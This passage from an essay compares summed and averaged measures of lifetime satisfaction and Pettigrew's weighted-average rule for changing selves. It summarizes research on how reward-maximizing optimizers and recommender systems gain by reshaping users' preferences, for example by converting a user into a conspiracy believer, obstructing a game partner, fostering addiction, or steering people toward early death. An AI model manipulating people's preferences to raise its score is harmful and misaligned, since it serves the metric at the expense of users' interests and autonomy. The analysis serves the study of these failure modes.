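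An optimizer could also give people new desires that involve genuine attraction, and Heathwood would count fulfilling them as a real gain. He concedes that genuine attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, because people often choose things that don't appeal to them. An optimizer that inferred people's desires from their behaviour would count every radio the radio man turns on as a full gain for him.

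### Could the long modest life be better?

Heathwood also doubts that adding up satisfaction commits anyone to favoring the drab life as Parfit describes it. The Summative theory counts all of a person's desires about her life, including those about her life as a whole. Parfit assumes that he would prefer the fifty excellent years even while living the long life. He would then spend that whole life wishing for something he can't have, and this frustration could easily outweigh a few small pleasures a day. In the woman's case, if such a wish took away 1.5 a year, each of her 400 years would score −0.5, for a total of −200.

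To strengthen Parfit's argument, Heathwood supposes that the person in the long life has no whole-life preferences and takes each day as it comes. The sum then does favour the long life. An optimizer could keep her from forming whole-life preferences by discouraging her from thinking about her life as a whole.

Heathwood argues that the long life is better. A life twice as long as Parfit's fifty years, and about 95 per cent as good in each year, is surely better than the fifty years. A life of two hundred years, only slightly less good again, is better still. If we keep doubling the length and slightly lowering the quality, we eventually reach an immensely long life that is barely worth living. Each life is better than the one before it, so the last must be better than the first, provided that "better than" is transitive (if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than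 A). Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have denied that it is transitive, but Heathwood thinks this undeniable.

He adds that Parfit can't avoid the problem by appealing to preferences about whole lives. Most people would prefer each life in the series to the one before it, and someone who noticed this about their own preferences and reasoned consistently would come to prefer the last life to the first.

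The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had accepted a similar conclusion by 1927, though he predicted that some moralists would find it repugnant. He thought people resist it because they can't properly imagine enormous lengths of time and because they care less about the far future than is reasonable. Parfit discusses this bias about the future at length elsewhere in the same book, and Heathwood finds it curious that he never asks whether it explains his own preference.

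Parfit could resist the corresponding argument about populations at its first step, by saying that we make things better by making existing people happier, not by adding happy people. Heathwood sees no plausibility in a similar reply about a single life, because the added years go to someone who already exists. But this contrast may be less sharp on Parfit's own view of identity, because two stages of a life separated by thousands of years might share no memories, intentions or values. Adding the later stage would then look rather like adding another person.

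The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the summed score requires. Each step doubles the length of the life and lowers its quality by only 5 per cent. A life that starts as forty years at a steady 6 takes thirty-five steps to fall just below 1, and by then it lasts more than a trillion years. By the summed score, a life at that level is better than the original once it lasts just over 240 years. Someone could accept every step of Heathwood's argument and still refuse to exchange forty years at 6 for 400 years at 1.

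## What goes wrong when satisfaction is averaged over time?

The time-averaged score also ranks forty years at 6 above 400 years at 1, because they average 6 and 1. A long drab life at 0.1 a year averages 0.1 whether it lasts 5,000 years or five million, whereas Parfit's fifty excellent years average 10. An optimizer that maximizes the average therefore has no reason to prolong a life that is barely worth living.

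Averaging avoids favoring the drab life by giving length no value. But this conflicts with the first step of Heathwood's argument, because a hundred years at 9.5 average less than fifty at 10, although few people would turn down the extra fifty years. Averaging also still favors the addictive drug, since the version that added 2 to each of the woman's forty years raises her average from 6 to 8.

### Lengthening the easy years

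Suppose the woman's satisfaction falls from 9 to 5 after ten years because she develops ambitions that are hard to fulfil. Her average over forty years is 6. An optimizer could raise it to 8 by delaying those ambitions by twenty years, which would give her thirty years at 9 and ten at 5. Her score would improve because she was easy to please for longer, even though the optimizer hadn't helped her achieve anything.

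An optimizer could also create an easy stage from scratch (a manufactured stage, since its preferences exist only because the optimizer produced them). Suppose it spends two years changing what she wants. She doesn't welcome this, and her satisfaction in those years is only 2. Afterwards she wants so little that her satisfaction is 9 in each of the remaining thirty-eight years:

((2 × 2) + (38 × 9)) ÷ 40 = 346 ÷ 40 = 8.65

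If the optimizer can then prolong the easy period to 78 years, the average rises again:

((2 × 2) + (78 × 9)) ÷ 80 = 706 ÷ 80 = 8.825

Each of the two bad years falls 7 short of 9, so a life of T years averages 9 − 14/T, which approaches 9 as T grows. The extra forty years add 360 to the sum but raise the average by only 0.175, so an optimizer that averages gains much less from prolonging her life than one that sums. Most of its gain comes from changing her, which raises her average above the original 6 if her life lasts more than four years and eight months.

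Her satisfaction in each of the two years of change could be far lower than 2, and the change would still raise her lifetime average. It could fall almost to −51 in a forty-year life and almost to −111 in an eighty-year life, because a longer life has more easy years afterwards to offset the harm.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues study this incentive by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The standard model includes the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Because it has only one reward function, the model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

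The Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule specifies how an action affects both the world and the person. One step can therefore have several values, depending on which cognitive state the person evaluates it from.

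The real-time objective evaluates each step by the preferences the person has at that step. If the process lasts H steps, numbered from 0, and rₜ is the reward that the person's cognitive state at step t assigns to that step, then:

real-time total = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1)

This is the summed score with steps in place of years, and dividing it by H gives the time-averaged score. The two scores rank policies the same way when H is the same for every policy, so results about one also apply to the other.

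The idea has an obvious appeal, since the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems already pursue something close to it. Developers who train these systems by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn more reward, usually reward engagement such as clicks. A click reflects what the user wants at the time, including anything that earlier recommendations led the user to want. (The paper also compares seven other objectives, which count different selections of the person's preferences.)

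A designer who treats the person's cognitive state as another fact about the world, and uses a single reward function that depends on it, still has to choose which version of the person evaluates each step. On the most straightforward reading, this approach is equivalent to the real-time objective.

### When it pays to convert Bob

In the conspiracy example, the system chooses at each step whether to show Bob the material. The first showing scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because he is then a believer. Showing it at all H steps gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), or an average of 100(H − 2)/H per step.

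To see when this gives a higher score, we also need the value of doing nothing. An appendix to the paper gives this value in a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 per step and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energized her, she values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. With these values, the system's two simplest policies for Bob compare as follows.

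| Number of steps | Average if the system always influences Bob | Average if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 | 98 | 10 |

From the third step on, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him, and stopping after that would not improve the score. One step without conspiracy material would return Bob to his original state, but Bob as a believer would rate that step at −100, and his original self would rate each later step without the material at only 10.

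Defenders of the real-time objective can reply that if these numbers are right, converting Bob is the right thing to do, because he has one very bad step and then as many very good ones as the process allows. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we may add up rewards over time and compare rewards from different stages, and that philosophers dispute both assumptions. Parfit, for example, objects to adding up satisfaction.

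Another reply is that the −100 must be too small. If the original Bob really objects to spending the rest of the process as a believer, he should object more when the process is longer. With ten steps, he would have to rate the first step below −800 to make influence a losing policy. But if he may adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, the believer should be allowed to as well, and could rate each later step at 200. The original Bob would then need an even lower number. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the adjustments never reach a stable point.

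Influence can also be much less dramatic. In one imagined example, a robot helps a human player in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. The player gets a bonus for doing tasks she likes, and at first she likes only handling plates. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who liked only onions could collect up to two more bonus points per soup than one who liked only plates. Doing a task makes her like it more. Her preference for onions is a number from 0 to 1, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1, from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The robot can therefore raise the real-time total without persuading her of anything. It can block her way to the plates until she gives up and carries onions, which leaves her with a preference that the game satisfies more often.

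### Why looking further ahead makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this in their Theorem 1. It applies when the process has finitely many states and actions, and the outcome of every action is certain. The person has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. The person becomes influenced only if the system takes a particular action in a state of the world that it can reach, and then stays influenced permanently.

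Let A be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without ever influencing the person. Let B be the long-run average that some policy can earn starting just after the influence. By the theorem, if B exceeds A and the horizon H is long enough, every policy that is best by the real-time objective influences the person.

The proof works because influence brings a one-off loss and a recurring gain. The system can reach the point of influence in a finite number of steps, and whatever it loses on the way is a fixed amount. From then on, it scores about B − A more per step than the best policy without influence. This gain grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it exceeds the fixed loss if the process runs long enough. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as H grows, so a miserable start of any fixed length has no effect on the long-run average.

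Bob's case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since inaction returns him to his original state, but the table shows directly that influencing him produces a higher score. The woman's case meets the conditions if the change in her is permanent. She can average at most 6 a year without the change, and she gets 9 a year after it. Her two years at 2 lower her total by 8 compared with two years at 6. The extra 3 a year afterward makes up that loss in two years and eight months.

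Influence can lose in the long run when the theorem's condition that B exceed A fails. In another of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influence scores −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step because the influenced person becomes steadily harder to satisfy. Influence has the higher total if the process lasts between 6 and 15 steps. It leads by 19 to 15 after 15 steps but trails by 15 to 16 after the sixteenth.

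Shortening the horizon removes some of the incentive. A system that looks only two steps ahead would not influence Bob. But other kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait increases engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon extended to avoid clickbait might be long enough for a recommender to gain from making its users addicted.

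### Ending a life early

An optimizer can also raise an average by removing the periods that fall below it. If the woman's life ended after her ten good years, her average satisfaction would rise from 6 to 9, even though her total satisfaction would fall from 240 to 90.

Early death would score even higher than the manufactured stage. Suppose the optimizer lets her have her ten good years at 9, spends two years at 2 changing her preferences, and then gives her twenty-eight easy years at 9. Her average is 8.65, the same as before, since order makes no difference. But her average after the ten good years is 9, and any later year below 9 would lower it, so an optimizer that could either manipulate her or end her life at that point would end her life. More generally, if the first year of someone's life were the best, their average would be highest if they died at the end of it.

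This matters even if the optimizer never kills anyone deliberately. Suppose that after ten years the woman can choose between two jobs that would satisfy her equally, one of them safe and the other with a 10 per cent chance of killing her on the first day. The safe job gives an average of 6. The dangerous one gives an expected average of (0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 9) = 6.3, so the optimizer would steer her towards it. Sedating her through her duller years would also raise the score if unconscious time didn't count towards the length of her life. The result would differ again if that length were measured by how long her life felt instead of by the clock.

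The philosophical objection is that the short life's higher average doesn't make anything better for her. Both lives contain the same first ten years, and the long one adds thirty more in which the world is still partly as she wants it and she may very much want to go on living. If the short life is better, those thirty years must make her life worse, although none of them is bad. Views that judge populations by their average wellbeing face a similar objection, because removing everyone below the average would raise it.

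A time average of satisfaction is the same wherever the mediocre years fall in a life. The argument that mediocre years can spoil a life the way weak final chapters spoil a novel therefore doesn't support averaging, because weak chapters do different damage at the end of a novel than in the middle.

### Do people rate lives by their average?

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) reported three studies in which participants rated lives from short descriptions. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added (five in one version). This is the James Dean effect that Raibley mentions, named after the film star who died at 24.

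Participants showed the reverse pattern for terrible lives, rating them as more desirable if they continued for some moderately bad years than if they ended abruptly. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived Stalin's labour camps. In all three studies, participants also tended to neglect a life's length when judging its overall quality.

A sum predicts the opposite of both effects, because pleasant years add to a life's value and bad years subtract from it. An average fits them well. Adding five years at 5 to ten years at 9 lowers the average from 9 to about 7.7, and adding five years at −4 to ten years at −8 raises it from −8 to about −6.7. An average also explains why length made little difference, because extending a life at a constant level of satisfaction doesn't change its average.

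However, the effects were weaker when the researchers put the moderately intense years in the middle of a life instead of at the end. People who averaged over time would have reacted equally to both arrangements, so these participants apparently gave the ending extra weight, much as people do when they remember a painful episode.

Earlier experiments had found that people neglect duration when they judge their own experiences. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of varying length and intensity. The viewers rated their feelings during each clip and then rated the clip overall. In a second experiment, 96 people watched the same clips, and some later ranked them from memory by how much each had contributed to the overall pleasantness or unpleasantness of the experience.

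*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) extends the finding about endings. It reports that people's ratings of a life also depend on what happens after the person dies, and suggests that these events affect ratings much as events at the end of life do. The study did not repeat the earlier design, but it is further evidence that people do not rate lives by averaging, because events after a death cannot change the average satisfaction of the years before it.

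Even if people did rate lives by their average, an optimizer wouldn't necessarily be right to do the same, because rating a finished life on paper is different from deciding whether someone should have more years. A participant who preferred the description of a wonderful but shorter life might still be horrified if a doctor withheld treatment to keep the patient's average from falling.

### Holding the length fixed

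A defender of averaging can reply that it was meant only for periods of equal length, which is close to how Kahneman uses it. Average temperature is useful for comparing one week with another, even though leaving out the cold days would raise the average without improving the weather. If the length is fixed at forty years, the optimizer can't raise the woman's score by ending her life after ten.

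The reply works for measurement, but an optimizer's choices often affect how long people live. If it may only compare lives of equal length, it can't use the score to choose between a safe job and a dangerous one, or between treating an illness and leaving it alone. Most important decisions change a person's life expectancy at least slightly, so the score would rarely apply.

Alternatively, the optimizer could add up her satisfaction over however long she lives and always divide by forty. Dying after ten years would then score 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25, well below 6. But dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order, so this rule ranks lives exactly as the sum does, and 400 years at 1 would score 10. The ranking also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every year's satisfaction raises each true average by 1 and keeps their order the same. Under the new rule, however, the years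 after an early death still contribute nothing, so the ranking can change.

If the optimizer ignored everything after the fortieth year, the long drab life would lose its advantage, but the optimizer would have no reason to keep her alive past that year. If it instead counted only the years she would have lived without its help, curing an illness that would have killed her after ten years would add nothing to her score, because the score would cover only those ten years.

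Fixing her lifespan at any length prevents only the gains that come from changing how long she lives. Her original life and the one with the manufactured stage both last forty years, but the manufactured stage still raises the average from 6 to 8.65. Carroll and colleagues also fix the number of steps before comparing policies, and with three or more steps, optimizing the real-time objective still turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

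## How does Pettigrew's weighted average work, and why average?

In the stage-weighted score, every stage rates the whole outcome, not only its own years. Pettigrew bases a decision rule on this score and calls the rule the Aggregate Utility Solution.

To use the rule, Aneri first lists the possible states. Each state specifies what happens in the world and what utilities she has at each time. Joining the police and coming to love conformity is therefore a different state from joining with her values unchanged, even if her working days would be identical.

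She then works out the stage-weighted score of each state from the ratings of the selves who exist in it. The future conservation officer has no say about a life in the police, because in that life she never exists. If the past, present and future selves have equal weights, Aneri's figures give these scores:

| State | Past, present and future ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Police, values change | 2, 2, 18 | 7.3 |
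| Police, values stay the same | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Conservation | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

Finally, she allows for uncertainty by calculating the expected utility of each act, using the scores of the states as utilities and her present credences (her degrees of confidence at the time of the choice) as probabilities. If she is sure that police work will change her, she should join, since joining scores 7.3 and conservation scores 6. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, joining scores (0.5 × 7.3) + (0.5 × 2), or about 4.7, so she should choose conservation. The two careers tie when the chance is 75 per cent.

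The answer also depends on the weights. If Aneri ignores her past self and is sure that she will change, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below 3/4. Choosing the weights is a separate problem, and so is finding a scale that fits all her selves.

### Why beliefs need no averaging

Aneri's beliefs will change too, but the rule uses only her present ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle may justify this. It requires a person's present confidence in something to equal the confidence she expects to have later. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60 or 70 per cent confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 65 per cent confident today. Her present beliefs would then already contain everything useful in her future ones.

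Pettigrew thinks the principle has exceptions. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. The principle still has exceptions if it is limited to rational future beliefs. Suppose that, given the evidence, it is rational to have any confidence between 44 and 47 per cent that the stock market will crash. A person at 45 per cent who knows that she will drift to 46 without learning anything new need not move to 46 now.

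He argues instead that a person should treat the beliefs of her other selves as evidence and weigh them by their reliability. He borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people in a room have the same evidence and reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine of them agree and are right, and one is wrong, but nobody can predict which one. You reach a conclusion and are 90 per cent confident in it. If you ask one of the others at random and she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50 per cent, because you and she are equally likely to be the one who is wrong. If she agrees, it should rise to 100 per cent, because two people who agree must be in the majority.

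Averaging your confidence with hers would give the right answer when she disagrees, since the average of 90 and 10 is 50. But when she agrees, averaging would leave you at 90. The same reasoning applies if the other nine people are your own future selves.

Aneri can learn that she would love conformity if she became a police officer, and update her beliefs accordingly. But on Pettigrew's view, that future love of conformity is no evidence that conformity is better than she now thinks. If she took note of her future values and then decided by her current ones, she would have used the information but still given her future values no weight.

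### The alternatives he rejects

Alternatively, we could say that Aneri's real values never change, because she always values getting whatever she prefers at the time. We would then measure how far she gets what she wants at each moment of a possible life and combine the results, perhaps by adding them, which is the same as using the summed score.

Pettigrew objects with the example of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she will badly want to have written a book but care little for the writing itself. Once the book is finished, she will no longer care about having written it. She will therefore never have what she wants at the time she wants it, and a score that counts only moments when she does gives her no reason to begin. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write the novel. If each of her selves rates her whole life, the years in which she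 longs for a finished novel count in favour of writing it. He does not object to a version of the unchanging-values view that works this way, because it is then his own view with equal weights.

Another alternative is to follow Aneri's preferences about her own preferences. These can change along with the preferences they concern, and Pettigrew also asks why they should have any special authority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes she preferred Virginia Woolf has conflicting attitudes. She could try to change her tastes or drop the wish, and he sees no principled reason to favor the wish. In a review of the book, David Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may think these higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially since he returns to them in a later chapter.

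Pettigrew rejects the view that preferences are opinions about objective value, because he doesn't believe in the exact facts about value that it requires. If it were true, Aneri could treat her future self like one of the people in the room, and her present opinion would be enough once she had updated it.

A more direct objection is that concern for one's other selves belongs inside one's present utilities and should not be weighed against them. The disagreement resembles the difference between two kinds of political representative. A delegate votes as the people she represents would wish, while a trustee relies on her own judgement of what their wishes and interests are worth. Under the Aggregate Utility Solution, Aneri acts rather like a delegate for all her selves, but if the objection is right, she should act like a trustee. On this view, her present ratings of 2 and 6 already reflect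 however much she cares about the contented police officer she might become. Including the officer's 18 as well would count that officer twice, so Aneri should take the conservation job.

Pettigrew answers this objection early in the book, crediting the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing him on it. He distinguishes the utilities a self has at a time from the utilities a person should use to make decisions, and asks how the second should depend on the first. His reply assumes that utilities are real features of a person's mind that help explain what she chooses. Some decision theorists think that utilities only summarise a person's preferences between acts. Pettigrew concedes that the objection would be correct on their view, because those preferences would already include whatever concern Aneri has for her other selves.

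This reply shows that the question makes sense, but it doesn't answer it. Someone can agree that utilities are real and still say that concern for one's future is one of the things a person values now. This position is harder to defend when the person has no such concern. If Aneri at twenty is indifferent to what she will want at sixty, her present utilities give those later wants no weight, even though she will have to live with the result of her choice.

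### Why not combine rankings?

Asking each self only to rank the options would be easier than measuring how strongly she prefers one to another. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions that look reasonable. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another if everyone in it does, that no single member always gets her way, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

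Pettigrew is willing to give up the last condition. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, violates it because a third option ranked between two others changes the gap in their points. A common complaint about this method is that voters can lie about their rankings to help a favourite. Selves don't submit ballots, but Pettigrew notices that a person might get the same effect by changing what she wants. In his example, someone who most wants to be a police officer, and next a librarian, could cultivate a strong dislike of libraries and so push police work to the top of the combined ranking. He doubts whether people can manage their preferences so skilfully, but an optimizer with enough influence over someone could do it for her.

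Pettigrew's main objection to using only rankings is that they leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose that in one life three selves rate option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. In another life, the ratings are 5, 1 and 6 for A, and 4, 10 and 4 for B. In both lives the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B, so a method that used only rankings would have to treat the two lives alike. But A has the higher average in the first life, 7 against 3, and B has the higher average in the second, 6 against 4.

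We could instead let each self calculate her own expected utility for each act, using her own beliefs, and then average the results. Pettigrew rejects this too, because people can agree on a conclusion for reasons that conflict or fail to connect. In one of his examples, two historians work in different archives, each containing one of two documents that would together prove a controversial theory. Each historian has found the document in her archive but thinks the other probably hasn't found hers, so both doubt the theory. Averaging their opinions would leave the theory in doubt, even though their documents together prove it. He concludes that we should combine people's reasons before their conclusions, which for a single person's selves means combining their utilities before bringing in probabilities.

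### Why a weighted average?

Pettigrew uses a principle and a mathematical result to argue for the weighted average over other ways of combining numbers, such as the median and the geometric mean. Under the principle of minimal mutilation, a combined set of ratings should be no further from the members' own ratings than necessary. The Dominance Theorem shows that only weighted averages satisfy this principle.

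He illustrates the principle with three people who rate going to the cinema and playing darts.

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
| First proposal | 6 | 1 |
| Second proposal | 6 | 4 |

If we plot each pair of ratings as a point on a graph, the second proposal is closer than the first to all three people's ratings. Its distance from Omar's is about 3.6 rather than 5.8, from Pepijn's about 5.4 rather than 8.2, and from Quentin's 1 rather than 2. The first proposal therefore departs from everyone's ratings more than necessary. The second is a weighted average of their ratings, with weights of 1/12 for Omar, 1/8 for Pepijn and 19/24 for Quentin.

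The Dominance Theorem, which Bruno de Finetti proved in the form used here, generalizes this. If a proposal isn't a weighted average of the members' ratings, some other proposal is closer to every member. Any change to a weighted average takes it further from at least one member.

The theorem relies on measuring distance in a straight line, as on a map, and it isn't obvious that disagreements between people work like distances on a map. Pettigrew therefore lists five conditions that a measure of disagreement should meet:

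- The order in which we list the items makes no difference.
- Adding an item that two people rate identically leaves the distance between them unchanged.
- On a single item, the distance grows continuously with the gap between the ratings.
- If two people are equally far from a third on some items, and one of them is closer on the rest, that one is closer overall.
- Swapping two of a person's ratings, so that she no longer agrees with someone about which item is better, increases the distance between them, and comparable swaps increase it equally.

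D'Agostino and Dardanoni show that only straight-line distance, or a measure that always ranks distances the same way, meets all five conditions. The last condition is the easiest to refuse. In Pettigrew's example, Anya rates four sports at 10, 7, 4 and 1, and Ben rates them at 8, 4, 6 and 2. The condition requires that swapping Anya's first two ratings move her exactly as far from Ben as swapping her last two. Straight-line distance meets it because it squares the gaps between their ratings, and the total of the squares rises from 18 to 42 after either swap. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, the total rises from 8 to 10 when we swap the first two ratings and to 12 when we swap the last two.

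A critic who accepts measuring distance by adding up the gaps between ratings can reject the conclusion that a compromise must be a weighted average. Suppose one self rates both police work and conservation at 0, and another rates both at 10. A compromise that rates police work at 10 and conservation at 0 is then 10 away from each self. The two selves are 20 apart, so nothing can be closer than 10 to both, and this compromise isn't ruled out even though it isn't a weighted average. If distance is measured in a straight line instead, rating both jobs at 5 is closer to both selves, at about 7.1 rather than 10. The example still gives Pettigrew some support, because it would be odd to favour police work on behalf of two selves who are both indifferent between the two jobs.

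A critic could also reject the principle of minimal mutilation. Adding Aneri's three ratings of a life in the police gives 22, which is further from each self's rating than 18 is, so the principle rules out adding. But someone who adds up satisfaction wants to know how much of it a life contains, not to find a rating close to each self's own.

Even if we accept both parts, Aneri learns little from them. The Aggregate Utility Solution uses only the selves' ratings of the life they actually share, and it allows different weights in different states. Any number from 2 to 18 is a weighted average of 2, 2 and 18 for some choice of weights. The argument therefore requires only that the score of a life in the police be between her lowest rating and her highest, and the weights determine where in that range it falls.

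Pettigrew also uses the argument to support the last step of his rule. For each possible state, he imagines a counterpart of the person who is certain that this state is the real one. Each counterpart rates an act by its utility in her state. The average of these ratings, weighted by the person's credences in the states, is the act's expected utility.

The argument covers credences as well as utilities, so an objection to averaging credences would also count against it. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads on each toss, and another is certain that the chance is 90 per cent. Both think the tosses are independent. Their average credence in heads on the second toss is 50 per cent, but it rises to 82 per cent if the first toss lands heads, so the average seems to lose the independence they agreed on. Pettigrew answers that a person who knows the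 tosses are independent, but doesn't know which way the coin is biased, should have exactly these credences, because heads on the first toss is evidence about the bias. The average is therefore consistent with believing that the tosses are independent.

### When the description changes the answer

Pettigrew acknowledges that the rule has a technical weakness. Its advice can depend on how much detail we use to describe the possible outcomes. He illustrates this with a decision about adoption, which he says he has struggled with for more than a decade.

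Someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. He rates becoming her parent at 2, whichever she is, and he rates not adopting at 1, which will never change. If he adopts, he will learn more about Sophie after five years and again after ten, and his values will change with his beliefs about her. When he is 75 per cent confident that she is one type, he will rate being the parent of that type at 6 and of the other type at −10. If he becomes certain of her type, he will rate being the parent of that type at 2 and of the other type at 0.

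Suppose first that we describe the outcome simply as becoming Sophie's parent. At 75 per cent confidence, he rates this at (0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × −10) = 2, and he also rates it at 2 when he is certain. All his selves agree, so whatever weights we give them, adopting scores 2 and the alternative scores 1.

Suppose we also specify what Sophie is really like and how his opinion develops. If we weight his selves now, at five years and at ten equally, the possible histories fall into three groups.

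| What happens after he adopts | His three ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| He leans one way at five years and the other way at ten | 2, plus 6 and −10 in either order | −2/3 |
| He leans the right way, then becomes certain and is right | 2, 6, 2 | 10/3 |
| He leans the wrong way, then becomes certain and is wrong | 2, −10, 0 | −8/3 |

In Pettigrew's calculation, each group has a probability of one third, so adopting scores 0 and the alternative scores 1. The extra detail has reversed the advice, even though the choice is the same.

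These probabilities are hard to accept, however, because they imply that the parent will be wrong half the times he is certain, whereas the rest of the example treats his later beliefs as sound responses to evidence. If he is always right when he is certain, the third group has a probability of zero and the second two thirds. Adopting then scores (1/3 × −2/3) + (2/3 × 10/3) = 2, the same as before.

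Another of his examples, adapted from work by Matthias Hild, avoids this problem. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura rates the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that it is the biography. Noni's ratings and confidence are the other way round. Each therefore rates seeing the film at (0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × −5) = 1, and their average is also 1, so they should go. But if we specify which film it is, one of them rates it at 3 and the other at −5. The average is then −1, so they should stay at home. Both want to go only because each thinks the film is probably the one she likes, and only one of them can be right.

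Two selves of one person could disagree in the same way if her confidence and tastes changed without new evidence. Pettigrew allows that such a change of confidence can be rational, as in the stock market example.

### Describing everything that any self cares about

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's ratings. For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, the description only needs to specify how much of each she feels. For someone whose values change, it must include everything that matters to any of her past, present or possible future selves. Maura and Noni should therefore use the description that says which film is showing, and stay at home.

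This makes sense as an account of what the right description would be. A person choosing for herself can also get fairly close to that description, because she has some idea of what people like her come to care about. For example, she can ask police officers what bothers them about the job.

The decision-maker can be someone other than the person whose values change. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) uses his account to ask when a government may nudge its citizens, that is, steer their choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would approve of it by their own standards. But if the nudge changes their values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change.

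A powerful optimizer makes the remedy much harder to apply, because the possible future selves then include every self it could produce. If it could make someone care about the number of stars, the description would have to include that number. In principle, almost any fact could matter to one of these selves, so the list of relevant facts might be endless. The designers could shorten the list by including only what would matter to the selves that the actions under consideration would produce. But they would then have to predict those concerns before the optimizer acted, and an optimizer that tried new ways of influencing people could easily produce concerns that nobody had predicted.

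If the description leaves out something that a new stage cares about, her rating will depend on her guess about it, as Maura's did. Two stages with conflicting guesses could then both favour an action that scores badly once the facts are filled in. An optimizer using the incomplete description would take that action even if its arithmetic were correct.

A complete description would prevent this mistake, but it would not stop an optimizer from changing Aneri to raise her score. If the optimizer made her love conformity so much that she rated her life in the police at 40 instead of 18, the equally weighted score of that life would rise from 7.3 to 14.7. This could happen without any improvement in her working day, even if the description included every detail of it.

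## How should the weights be set, and could an optimizer steer them?

Aneri can't use the weighted average to decide until someone chooses the weights. Pettigrew thinks that rationality allows almost any choice of weights, but that morality occasionally requires a person to give another self some weight. All of his guidance develops Parfit's idea that connectedness often matters more than personal identity. He thinks Aneri should give more weight to selves she has closer ties to, because she benefits from their sacrifices, shares memories and beliefs with them, or values the same things.

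### Past selves and their sacrifices

Many philosophers would give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Richard Hare imagines being offered a job as an engine driver, which he wanted as a small boy, just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò, 2023) reports Bykvist's view that a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. On that view, Blandine's years of wanting to play in a band have no bearing on her choice.

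Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, is an apparent counterexample to giving past values no weight. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should apparently call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that he is only tempted to act against them. If so, his present values already count against calling the priest, and his case gives no reason to consult his past ones. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God while standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest, because her values really have changed.

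Pettigrew finds a better reason in the case of Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university and leans slightly against it. Her late grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later put aside her own painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni knows that her grandmother wanted her to go to university, though she never said so. Pettigrew thinks Roshni may reasonably let this wish tip the balance.

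He likens Blandine's past selves to the grandmother. They practised and studied while their school friends enjoyed themselves, and without that work Blandine would not have a place to study physics. According to his Beneficiary Principle, a present self who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by past selves must give some weight to those selves' preferences.

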